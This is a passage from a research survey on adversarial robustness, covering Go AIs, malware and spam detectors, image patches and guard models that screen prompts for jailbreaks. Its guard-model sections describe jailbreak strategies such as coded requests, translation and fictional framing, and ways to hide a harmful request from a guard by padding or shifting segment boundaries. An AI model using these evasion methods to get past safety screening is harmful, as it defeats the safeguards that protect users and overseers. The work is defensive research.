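Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto new backgrounds and measured how much the accuracy of 20 adversarially trained image models fell when the backgrounds were random instead of from the object's own class. Accuracy fell more than it did for ordinary models in nine of the ten models trained with a limit on the total change to an image, and in five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each pixel. In one of the nine, accuracy fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

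This is consistent with the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who used adversarial training to remove non-robust features, because a background is robust in their sense if small pixel changes can't disguise it. An attacker who can photograph the object somewhere else can still change the background.

### Repeated repairs in Go

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose the board game Go as a setting that favors the defender. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and making a program robust need not weaken its play. A Go program has to judge whether a group of stones will survive and, like a detector, it can rely on a proxy to do so.

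They worked with KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a program that lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although the attacking program loses to amateurs and people can easily learn to defend against the attack.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding training games that started from positions based on the attack, at first 0.08% of the total. This worked against the original attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, a May 2023 version won 94.1% of 2,000 games against that attack without looking ahead. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against later versions.

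They tried two other defenses. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In the table, "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

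| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
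| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo was often harder to beat when it searched more. The retrained attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when that version used 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. In February 2024, the developer added positions from this attack and the gift attack to KataGo's training. Another cyclic attack still won most games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

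The nine-round version beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, losing only a low single-digit percentage of games. To test it against a new opponent, Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. This attacker also found a cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the compute spent on the defended program. Its win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched more, which shows that the training had helped. However, the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

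The transformer result is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Even the original attack won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, without having been trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that trains only against itself may rarely see the positions it misjudges.

KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's post about the work. Cyclic positions vary in the size of the ring, the space inside it and the state of the group it surrounds, among other things, and these differences combine into a huge number of cases. Self-play produces few of them, and the network's learning from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. Each attacker finds and exploits one or two weak cases, and the rest remain for the next attacker.

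The gift attack has a different cause. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. The developer notes that similar shapes occur in ordinary games, where the rule is almost never relevant and the shape is harmless. When the developer changed the rule, the network's predictions for the attack positions did not change. KataGo seems to have learned what the shape usually means and ignored the rare condition that reverses it.

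A later result gives more support for changing the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternated convolutional and transformer blocks. In games that started from 24 recorded openings already containing a ring, the original cyclic attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed network 23.91% of the time. Ju and colleagues trained both networks on human games, so self-play can't explain the difference. But they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, and the earlier repairs failed that test. The KataGo project moved its main training run to transformers in August 2026, citing strength and efficiency, which don't show whether the new networks resist cyclic attacks.

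### The case for retraining

Retraining can still be worth doing because it increases the compute needed to find attacks. Over the nine rounds in Go, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. This may not deter attackers for long, though, since a human expert could reproduce several of the attacks by hand once a program had found them.

Developers can also turn each missed example into many training examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce harmful output it would normally refuse. They took six strategies and assumed the developer had seen one successful example of each. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same approach to different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues used these, along with harmless queries, to retrain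 a guard model that screens prompts.

Averaged over three protected models, retraining cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of modified versions the guard had not seen by 93.6%. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. When the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations.

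Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. With one example per strategy, the rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15. They lost much more of their effectiveness on the modified versions than the retrained guard did, so the guard had evidently learned something broader than the wording of the examples.

It is hard to judge how much broader, because the modified versions closely resembled the originals. One, for instance, used a different code to disguise the request, and another added more examples to a long prompt. The guard had been trained on examples of all six strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a new one. The attackers also didn't adapt to the retrained guard, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways around it.

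Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, but the harmless queries in training and testing came from the same collection of user chats. Few ordinary chats contain coded text, so a guard could learn to flag all coded text and still raise few false alarms on this test.

Retraining after an attack also requires someone to notice it, and by then some harm may have occurred. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend retraining mainly where each failure does limited damage. A model may also improve in one area while getting worse in another. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one release more than halved exposure in the harm category its developer had targeted, but became less robust to persuasion.

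### Holding out whole families of variants

If new test examples are too similar to the old ones, the test can't show whether retraining fixed the underlying weakness or only taught the detector to catch the old examples. For instance, if a developer shuffles 1,000 imitations of one jailbreak and sets aside 200 for testing, the detector trains on 800 near-copies of the test examples. A better test is to group the variants into families by what they change, retrain on all the families but one, and test on the one left out. Repeating this for each family shows how much the detector learns about it from the others.

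Suppose a developer retrains a guard model this way, with four families of variants. The evasion rates below are hypothetical. The developer resets the threshold after each retraining to keep the false alarm rate at 1%, because otherwise the guard could seem to improve just by flagging more of everything.

| Family | Before retraining | Family included in training | Family held out | Share of gain retained |
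|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 60% | 3% | 8% | 91% |
| Translation | 50% | 4% | 44% | 13% |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 5% | 36% | 11% |
| Fictional framing | 55% | 6% | 50% | 10% |

The last column divides the improvement with the family held out by the improvement with it included. For translation, that is (50 − 44) / (50 − 4), or 13%. A developer who looked only at the results with every family included would think evasion had fallen to 6% or less. The held-out results show that the guard learned to handle misspellings from the other families, but catches most translations, paraphrases and fictional framings only after training on them. A fifth family would probably get through about as often as it did before the repair.

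The harmless test inputs should include the same kinds of changes as the attacks, such as translated harmless requests and harmless fiction. If the guard flags those as well, it has replaced one proxy with another, and its low evasion rate on translated attacks is little evidence that it recognizes harm.

Deciding what counts as a family of attacks takes judgment. The new cyclic attacks in Go looked like slight variations to people, but KataGo's repairs did not work against them. Holding out variants within a family, as well as whole families, is therefore useful. A detector that misses close variants of its training examples has learned only those examples. If it catches them but misses a held-out family, it has learned something about the form of the attack but not enough about the underlying property.

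Software developers can test a security patch in much the same way. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an attacking AI agent can read the defender's patch and look for a way around it. A patch counts as successful only if the software still builds and works, just as a retrained detector has to keep its false alarm rate down. The researchers also check whether a different exploit succeeds after the original stops working.

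The number of families limits how much a held-out test can establish. Six families with 1,000 variants each provide 6,000 test inputs, but only six observations of how the detector handles an unfamiliar kind of change. Even if the detector passes all six, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on new families runs from 0% to about 46%, assuming the six are a random sample of the families it will face. Attackers don't choose at random, so the real rate could be higher.

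## Padding: when added harmless content hides the harmful part

Retraining teaches a detector about changes its developer has already seen or imagined, but for padding, a developer can sometimes block every variant in advance. A padded input still contains everything that made the detector flag the original, so a detector whose score never falls when content is added will flag the padded version too, however much the attacker adds and however well they know the detector. But such a detector has to ignore most evidence that an input is harmless, so it catches less.

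### Good words and extra bytes

Spammers were padding their messages more than twenty years ago. In 2005, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured what happens when a spammer adds words that are typical of legitimate email. They tested two common kinds of filter, trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Both filters give each word a weight, add up the weights and compare the total with a threshold. In the simpler one, a naive Bayes filter, the weight of a word w is

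weight(w) = log [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

where P(w | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word that is four times as common in spam has a weight of log 4, or about 1.39. A word that is four times as common in legitimate email has a weight of −1.39, so adding it cancels the first word exactly.

A spammer who guessed the good words from public texts needed about 112 of them to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only 29. The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but 9 well-chosen words got half of its blocked spam through. Its larger negative weights made it more accurate on ordinary mail but also easier to defeat with padding.

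The only remedy Lowd and Meek knew was frequent retraining. The attacks cut the amount of spam that the two filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, but retraining restored it to about its original level. However, the attacks in this test apparently used the same word lists as the retraining data. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that developers can retrain a filter faster than spammers can find new words.

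Padding works on programs too, because an attacker can add bytes that the program never uses. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) attacked MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. They appended up to 10,000 bytes, less than 1% of the network's input, to each of 200 malicious files. When they chose the bytes to lower the network's malware score, 60% of the files passed as harmless, though some of these may have passed even without the added bytes. Random bytes had little effect, so the attack's success depended on the choice of bytes rather than the extra length.

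### Adding up the evidence or taking the maximum

Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags any program that scores at least 2. A malicious program has two suspicious features, with weights of +3 and +2, so it scores 5. The attacker adds four harmless features with weights of −1 each. The score falls to 1 and the program passes, although both suspicious features are still there.

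One fix is to forbid negative weights, so that harmless features have no effect on the score. The other is to use the highest weight in the program as its score. The table shows the results of both fixes for this program and two harmless ones, with the threshold unchanged.

| Program | Ordinary sum | Sum without negative weights | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware: +3, +2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Same malware with four features at −1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
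| Harmless: +2, four at −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large harmless program: eight at +0.5, four at −1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |

Both fixes catch the padded malware, but they also flag the first harmless program, which has one suspicious feature. In the ordinary sum, the program's harmless features correctly outweighed that one. Raising the threshold to 3 would clear this program, but the detector would then miss any malware whose only suspicious feature is the one worth +2.

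The two fixes give different results on the large harmless program. Like many large programs, it has many slightly suspicious features, which add up to a false alarm when there are no negative weights to offset them. Taking the maximum avoids this, but it would also miss malware whose evidence is spread across many weak features, such as eight at +0.5.

### Why additions cannot evade a monotone detector

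Both fixes produce a monotone detector, meaning one whose harm score can never fall when someone adds content. Let S be the set of features in an input, A any set of features that an attacker adds, f the score and t the threshold. The detector is monotone if, for every S and A,

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S)

If the detector flags the original input, then f(S) ≥ t. Then f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S) ≥ t, so the detector also flags the padded input.

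Both fixes meet the condition. With a sum of non-negative weights, f(S ∪ A) equals f(S) plus the weights of the new features, so it can't be less than f(S). With a maximum, f(S ∪ A) is the larger of f(S) and f(A), so again it can't be less than f(S).

This argument certifies every input the detector flags against additions of any size, but not against removals. An attacker who can only add content gains nothing by doing so. The miss rate under attack therefore equals the ordinary miss rate, and the gap defined earlier is zero, although the ordinary miss rate can still be high.

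The proof also assumes that adding content to a file never lowers its feature values. Whether this holds depends on how the developer defines the features. A feature that records whether a file contains a certain byte sequence can only change from no to yes as the file grows, and a count of that sequence can only go up. But the sequence's share of the file falls whenever someone adds anything else, so a detector that uses shares is vulnerable to padding even if all its weights are positive.

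Any detector that never drops a flag when features are added must flag every larger set that contains a flagged set. Its yes-or-no decision is then monotone, even if the score behind it is not. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz prove more generally that any classifier that is robust under a given threat model can be rewritten as a monotone one by changing how it processes its features. They also consider using only features that an attacker can hardly change, but reject this for malware because attackers can easily change almost every feature at least partly.

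### What the constraint costs

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues forbade negative weights in two malware detectors and two spam filters. After each training update, they set any negative weight to zero. One malware detector was MalConv, and the other looked for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker knew everything about each detector but could only add content.

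| Detector | Detection rate, ordinary | Detection rate, non-negative | Evasion rate, ordinary | Evasion rate, non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 97.2% | 88.8% | 95.4% | 0.6% |
| Byte sequences | 98.7% | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2006 emails | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spam filter, 2007 emails | 99.9% | 94.0% | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary detectors were easy to evade with padding. Adding seven words got every message past the 2006 spam filter, and four were enough for the 2007 one. The 4.6% of files that did not get past MalConv could probably have done so too. Their scores had been rounded to exactly 1, so the search had no direction to follow, and Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could get around this.

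For malware, the decline was almost entirely in missed detections. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, fell by about one percentage point or less. Fleshman and colleagues consider this acceptable because a low false alarm rate is usually the priority for security products. The 2006 spam filter did worse on both detection and precision. If its test emails had the same mix of spam and legitimate mail as the whole collection, its precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 15% of legitimate messages, up from about 5%.

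According to the proof, no files should have evaded the non-negative MalConv, but 0.6% still did. Fleshman and colleagues traced these evasions to the way MalConv handles short files, which it fills up to a fixed length with a special end-of-file marker. Malicious files in the training data were shorter than harmless ones on average, so the network had learned to treat the marker as slightly suspicious. Adding bytes to a file replaced some of the markers, which made the file look less suspicious. Random bytes worked just as well. The network was using file length as a proxy for malice, based on markers that were supposed to carry no information. Forcing the network to represent the marker as zeros would fix this.

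#### Choosing features that attackers can only add

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, chose features more carefully, by asking in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. An attacker can easily make a program import an extra library or open an extra file, but removing an import or a file operation may break the malware. These features therefore suit a monotone detector. The network addresses that a program contacts do not, because an attacker can swap one for another. Incer and colleagues kept all or part of eight of the 13 feature categories.

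They also found a way for a monotone detector to use evidence of harmlessness, as long as attackers can't forge it. A digital signature from a trusted company suggests that a program is safe, and attackers can easily remove one but have great difficulty obtaining one. So they defined the feature as the absence of the signature, which raises the score.

Incer and colleagues used 1.1 million Windows programs and tested each detector on scans from after its training period. On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware with a 1.0% false alarm rate, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% with a 0.9% false alarm rate. They call this loss of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the ordinary detector could use all the features, so the loss combines the effects of the monotone constraint and of discarding features. Their results don't show how much each contributed.

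An operator can recover most of the loss by running both detectors and flagging a program if either one flags it. In one test, this combination caught 73% of malware, nearly as much as the ordinary detector alone, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, and the ordinary one caught another 17%. Padding can defeat only the ordinary detector, so it can't lower the combined detection rate below 56%. However, each detector needs a stricter threshold than it would alone, because the combination raises a false alarm whenever either one does.

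*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar combination that won the defenders' round of a Microsoft competition. The system flagged a program if any of the system's components did, and one component was a monotone model that counted byte patterns. The model used absolute counts because padding would have diluted the malicious patterns in relative counts. Five attackers each tried to get 50 malicious programs past the defenses. Of the working variants, 23% evaded this system, compared with 94% for the organizers' baseline. No variant padded with harmless content evaded this system, but it also checked for unusual padding, so the monotone model may not fully explain that result.

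### MalSets, one change at a time

Earlier monotone detectors can use only features their developers selected before training, and they lose a good deal of accuracy. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried to reduce both problems with MalSets, an Android malware detector. They started from an ordinary network and changed one part at a time, which shows what each change contributes.

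Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play. A standard tool represented each app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then gave it labels for 400 new apps every month. They tested it on the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The strongest of the five attackers knew the whole model and always added the piece that lowered the score most.

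The table shows the evasion rate under that attack and the F1 score without any attack. The F1 score combines precision P and the detection rate R as 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100.

| Design | F1 score, no attack | Evasion rate, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5 | 100.0% |
| Separate processing of each string, sum pooling | 40.9 | 99.9% |
| Max pooling instead of sum pooling | 45.7 | 99.5% |
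| Text encoder, same 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 97.1% |
| Text encoder, all strings | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| Monotone head added (MalSets) | 38.4 | 0.0% |

#### Sum pooling

The ordinary network takes a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that record which known strings an app contains. Its first layer multiplies this list by a table of weights. Because every entry is one or zero, this amounts to looking up the table's row for each string in the app and adding the rows. Herzog and colleagues call this sum pooling. To confirm the equivalence, they rebuilt a trained network in this form and got exactly the same results without retraining it.

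Each position in the pooled list is called a channel. The rows can contain negative numbers, so a harmless string can cancel a malicious one in the same channel, just as good words cancel suspicious ones in a spam filter. Among the channels that raise the malware score, the share that were active fell from 28% to 13% under the strongest attack.

#### Max pooling

With max pooling, each channel takes its highest value across all the strings. Adding strings can raise that value but never lower it, so the malicious evidence remains. Max pooling improved the F1 score by 4.8 points and cut the weakest attacker's evasion rate with random padding from 66.1% to 48.5%. But the strongest attacker still succeeded 99.5% of the time, and one of the other attacks worked better than before.

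The remaining weakness is in the head, the final layer that turns the channels into a score. Suppose one channel measures evidence that an app is malicious, another measures evidence that it is harmless, and the head subtracts the second from the first. An app with values of 3 and 0 scores 3. If the attacker adds a string that raises the harmless channel to 4, the score falls to −1, although the malicious channel is still at 3. The measurements fit this explanation. When Herzog and colleagues attacked the max-pooling model with the text encoder and all strings, the channels that raise the score did not change, while the share of score-lowering channels that were active rose from 63% to 71%.

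MalConv also used max pooling, followed by a layer without constraints, and padding defeated it in much the same way.

#### Open vocabulary

A fixed list of strings goes out of date quickly. Eighty-five percent of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year, and the list of 10,000 covered about 27% of the strings in the median app. Herzog and colleagues replaced the list with a text encoder, a model that turns any string, even a new one, into numbers. On the same 10,000 strings, the encoder slightly lowered the F1 score. Letting it process every string raised the score to 48.1, the highest of any detector they tested.

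The encoder came out in 2024, so it might have learned something about apps from the test period. Three older encoders reached similar scores, so this probably doesn't explain the result.

#### Monotone head

The last change was to forbid negative weights in the head. With max pooling, additions can't lower any channel, and without negative weights, a higher channel can't lower the score. The whole detector is therefore monotone. None of the five attacks got a detected app through, which, given the proof, mainly confirms that the implementation was correct.

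When Herzog and colleagues barred negative weights from only the last layer of the ordinary network, the strongest attack still succeeded every time, because harmless strings could cancel malicious ones before they reached that layer. Barring negative weights from every layer stopped the attacks but cut the F1 score from 37.5 to 13.1. Max pooling lets the layers that process each string use negative weights freely, so the network keeps more of its ability to tell strings apart.

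The guarantee does not require max pooling. A version with sum pooling and a monotone head also had an evasion rate of zero, because the values it computed for each string were never negative. Its F1 score was 36.3, about two points lower than that of MalSets.

#### How good the result is

The monotone head lowered the F1 score by 9.7 points, or 20%, a smaller drop than other monotone detectors had on the same data. When Herzog and colleagues made them monotone, a set of decision trees lost 37% and the ordinary network lost 65%. Without an attack, MalSets still had a higher F1 score than ten of the twelve earlier detectors in the comparison, one of which was monotone.

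Even so, 38.4 is a low score. A detector would get it if it caught 38.4% of malware and 38.4% of its flags were correct. The open vocabulary also helped the monotone version less than one might expect. A monotone detector with max pooling, a fixed list of 100,000 strings and no text encoder scored 40.5, slightly more than MalSets. The main advantage of MalSets over that detector was that its confidence better indicated which of its decisions were wrong, which helps analysts choose what to review.

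### When padded samples enter retraining

In practice, analysts would label some padded malware each month, and the detectors could be trained on it. Herzog and colleagues simulated this by having the strongest attacker alter every malicious app from January 2022 onward. One version of the attacker stopped adding code as soon as an app passed as harmless, while the other continued until the detector classified the app as harmless with enough confidence that an analyst was unlikely to label it.

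| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, first attacker | F1, second attacker | Evasion, first | Evasion, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Same design without monotone head | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Best earlier detector (DRMD) | 43.6 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 26.0% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 17.7 | 55.4% | 49.5% |
| Linear model | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

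Retraining on padded apps helped some detectors a great deal. It cut the evasion rate of the version of MalSets without a monotone head from 96.5% to 24.5%. Against the first attacker, that version's F1 score was only 1.7 points below that of MalSets, about as much as results varied between training runs. Retraining did not help the linear model at all.

These results may make retraining look better than it is. The attackers took harmless code from the same collection every month, so the detectors could learn to discount that code. An attacker with a fresh source of harmless code might do better, but the experiment didn't test this. MalSets doesn't depend on what the attacker adds, so its result would be the same.

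Which design is better therefore depends on how common padding is. If attackers rarely pad their malware, the monotone head loses nearly ten points for little benefit. If most of them do, MalSets is better against both attackers, and its advantage over the same design without the monotone head is clear against the second.

### What padding defenses do not cover

An attacker can still evade a monotone model by removing malicious features, as Microsoft notes in an explanation of these models. This is usually harder than adding harmless features, because the malware has to keep working. In the competition that Quiring and colleagues won, one team got all 50 programs past their system by encoding the malicious part so that its features no longer appeared in the file. Herzog and colleagues leave removal and disguise out of their threat model.

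A defense built only for additions can also be the wrong choice when attackers can make other changes. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone detectors had the best provable accuracy against insertions into PDF files. But detectors trained to withstand certain insertions and deletions did better against attackers who could make any change.

Encoding hides malicious code in a file, but the code still has to run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* therefore applies the same idea to a log of what a program does. New entries can't lower the score, so harmless-looking activity can't offset a harmful action.

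Monotone detectors also depend on clean training data. Herzog and colleagues warn that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless apps that later become training examples. If the detector learns to treat those features as ordinary, malware that contains them may score too low to be caught. The certificate would not cover that malware, because it covers only inputs that the detector catches. Incer and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the training data.

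Some malware differs from harmless programs only in what it lacks. Suppose a malicious app requests access to text messages and the internet, and a harmless messaging app requests the same access but also has a contact list and a settings page. The harmless app has every feature of the malicious one, so a monotone detector has to score it at least as high. The detector must therefore either flag both apps or miss the malicious one.

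This happens less often when the features capture more detail, because malware is then more likely to contain something that no harmless app does. Herzog and colleagues report that it applied to 32% of the malware when the detector could use 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% with all strings.

Resistance to padding doesn't help a detector recognize new malware. A monotone detector that Incer and colleagues trained on data up to February 2014 caught 56.7% of malware right afterward, but only 32.7% in June. The ordinary detector also declined, from 69.3% to 44.8%, so both need regular retraining.

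### Scoring a long text in segments

An attacker can hide a harmful request in a long, mostly harmless document. Suppose a guard model divides the text into 50 segments and scores each for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The segment with the harmful request scores 0.95, and the other 49 score 0.01 each. The average is about 0.03, so a guard that averages the scores would let the text through. The maximum is 0.95, and adding more harmless segments can't lower it.

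The cost is that every segment is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless segment has a probability p of triggering a flag, and the segments are independent, the probability that a harmless text of n segments triggers at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per segment, this gives the following rates for whole texts.

| Number of segments | False alarm rate for the whole text |
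|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

Segments of the same text are usually not independent, since they share a topic and a style. For 50 segments, the true false alarm rate for the whole text could be anywhere from 0.1%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 5%, if they never do. A developer should therefore measure the rate on whole harmless documents. To guarantee a rate of at most 0.1% for a text of 50 segments, however dependent they are, the rate per segment must be at most 0.002%, or one in 50,000. A threshold that strict will miss more harmful segments.

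Padding would work again if the guard used a higher threshold for long texts than for short ones to keep their false alarm rates equal. An attacker could add harmless segments until the text was long enough for the higher threshold, and a harmful segment that the guard would have flagged in a short text would then pass. To prevent this, the operator has to either apply one threshold to every length, chosen for the longest text the system accepts, or tolerate more false alarms on long texts.

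#### Where the segments begin and end

Taking the maximum segment score protects against added harmless segments, but harmless words added within a segment can still lower its score. Herzog and colleagues make this point about an earlier spam filter that scored emails in segments. An attacker can dilute the harmful passage by mixing harmless sentences into it, so the guard's scoring within each segment also has to resist padding.

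An attacker can also change where the segments begin. If the guard cuts a text every 500 words, adding 250 words at the start shifts every boundary. A harmful passage that used to fit in one segment may now be split between two, and each part may look harmless on its own.

Overlapping segments reduce this problem. If each segment has 500 words and a new one starts every 250 words, any passage of up to 250 words fits within at least one segment. A text of 25,000 words then has 99 segments instead of 50, which roughly doubles the computation and raises the false alarm rate to at most 9.9%.

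A full guarantee against text added before or after the original requires starting a new segment at every word. The padded text then still contains all the original segments, so the maximum score can't fall. This takes far more computation, and text inserted in the middle can still split some of the original segments.

#### When added text changes the meaning

Adding unused code to malware leaves it just as harmful, but adding words to a message can make it harmless, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it. A monotone detector stops padding by guaranteeing that added content never lowers its score, so if it flags the insult alone, it must also flag the message that condemns the insult. This mistake is an invariance error.

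A developer could let a second model read the whole text and cancel flags on quotations, fiction or criticism. But attackers could then add misleading context, such as a sentence that presents a real request as a quotation. Sending flagged texts to a human reviewer avoids letting a model cancel flags, but is practical only if there are few enough false alarms for people to review.

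## Stickers: finding the patch or making it irrelevant

A monotone detector defeats padding because added content leaves the harmful part in place. An adversarial patch, such as a sticker in front of a camera, replaces part of the scene, but it covers only a limited region, and the rest of the image usually still shows what the object is. Some defenses try to find the patch and erase it, so they depend on what patches look like. Others cover each part of the image in turn and compare the model's predictions, which requires a limit on the patch's size but no knowledge of its appearance.

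### The toaster and the stop sign

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a sticker that caused image classifiers to output "toaster". A standard classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. With the sticker also on the table, it labeled the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. The same sticker worked in many scenes and positions, so an attacker would not have to know the scene in advance.

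A picture of a real toaster had much less effect than the patch. Brown and colleagues believe the patch works because a photograph may contain several objects but has only one correct label. The network therefore learns to pick out the most salient object, and the patch is more salient to it than any real object. On this account, the network uses salience as a proxy for the right label. A version of the patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect, so an attacker can vary a patch's appearance.

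Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers that resembled graffiti on a real stop sign, which any driver would still have recognized. The classifier they attacked misread the sign as they intended in 100% of images taken in the lab and 84.8% of video frames taken from a moving car.

That classifier received images already cropped to the sign, but a car first has to find the sign in the scene. Models that locate and label objects in a whole scene are known as object-detection models. According to *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), the stickered signs did not fool standard models of this kind. The "currently" in the title was wise, as Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their attack to one of them. (What a commercial car would do is a separate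 matter, since it depends on more than one model's answer.)

### What patch detectors look for

A patch is adversarial because its content changes the model's output. Most patch detectors instead look for something that tends to accompany that effect. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defenses, nine of which try to find or suppress the patch.

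LGS smooths regions with sharp texture, meaning large differences between neighboring pixels. This often works because many patches look like colorful noise, but an attacker can make a patch smoother. Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, which roughly means that their pixel values are hard to predict. Harmless things such as foliage can have high entropy too. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard are models trained on examples of patches, so their proxy is resemblance to those examples. DIFFender and NutNet use generative models to find regions that don't look like ordinary images, so they may miss a patch made to look like an ordinary picture.

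Zmask comes closer to the underlying property because it checks for unusually strong activity inside the attacked network. On average, though, it gave the second-least protection of the nine, just ahead of DIFFender, so choosing a good signal does not guarantee a good defense.

Zheng and colleagues tested the defenses on 94,000 images carrying 94 types of patches from 13 attacks. Most of the tests used patches that hide people from object-detection models. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of people a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the person's true box enough.

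Across 11 object-detection models, the average score under attack was 30.7 without a defense, 76.5 with NutNet, 76.1 with PAD, 75.9 with NAPGuard and 60.9 with SAC. If the attacker can choose the patch, the worst combination of patch and model matters more than the average. The worst-case scores were 55.8 for NutNet, 46.9 for NAPGuard, 41.0 for PAD and 20.6 for SAC.

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than the other defenses. NutNet was only average at this, yet attacks succeeded least often against it. Some earlier studies judged defenses only by how well they located patches. A developer should instead measure whether the protected model detects the person despite the patch.

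#### Natural-looking patches

Three of the attacks in the next table produce ordinary patches, and the other two, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce patches that look like natural pictures. The scores are average precision for finding people.

| Attack | No defense | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 | 73.6 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 58.8 | 72.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
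| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 68.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73.5 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71.2 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

SAC added between 12 and 18 points against the ordinary patches, but 0.2 points or less against the natural-looking ones. The detector may have learned a proxy, but the natural-looking patches also did much less damage to begin with (first column), so there was less for any defense to recover.

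PAD added 9.7 and 13.4 points against the same two attacks, so a defense could still improve the results. The overlap between the regions SAC marked and the true patches was only 0.07% for GNAP and 1.3% for DM-NAP, compared with 21% to 32% for the ordinary patches. So SAC did miss the natural-looking patches, although the gains alone exaggerate how much that mattered.

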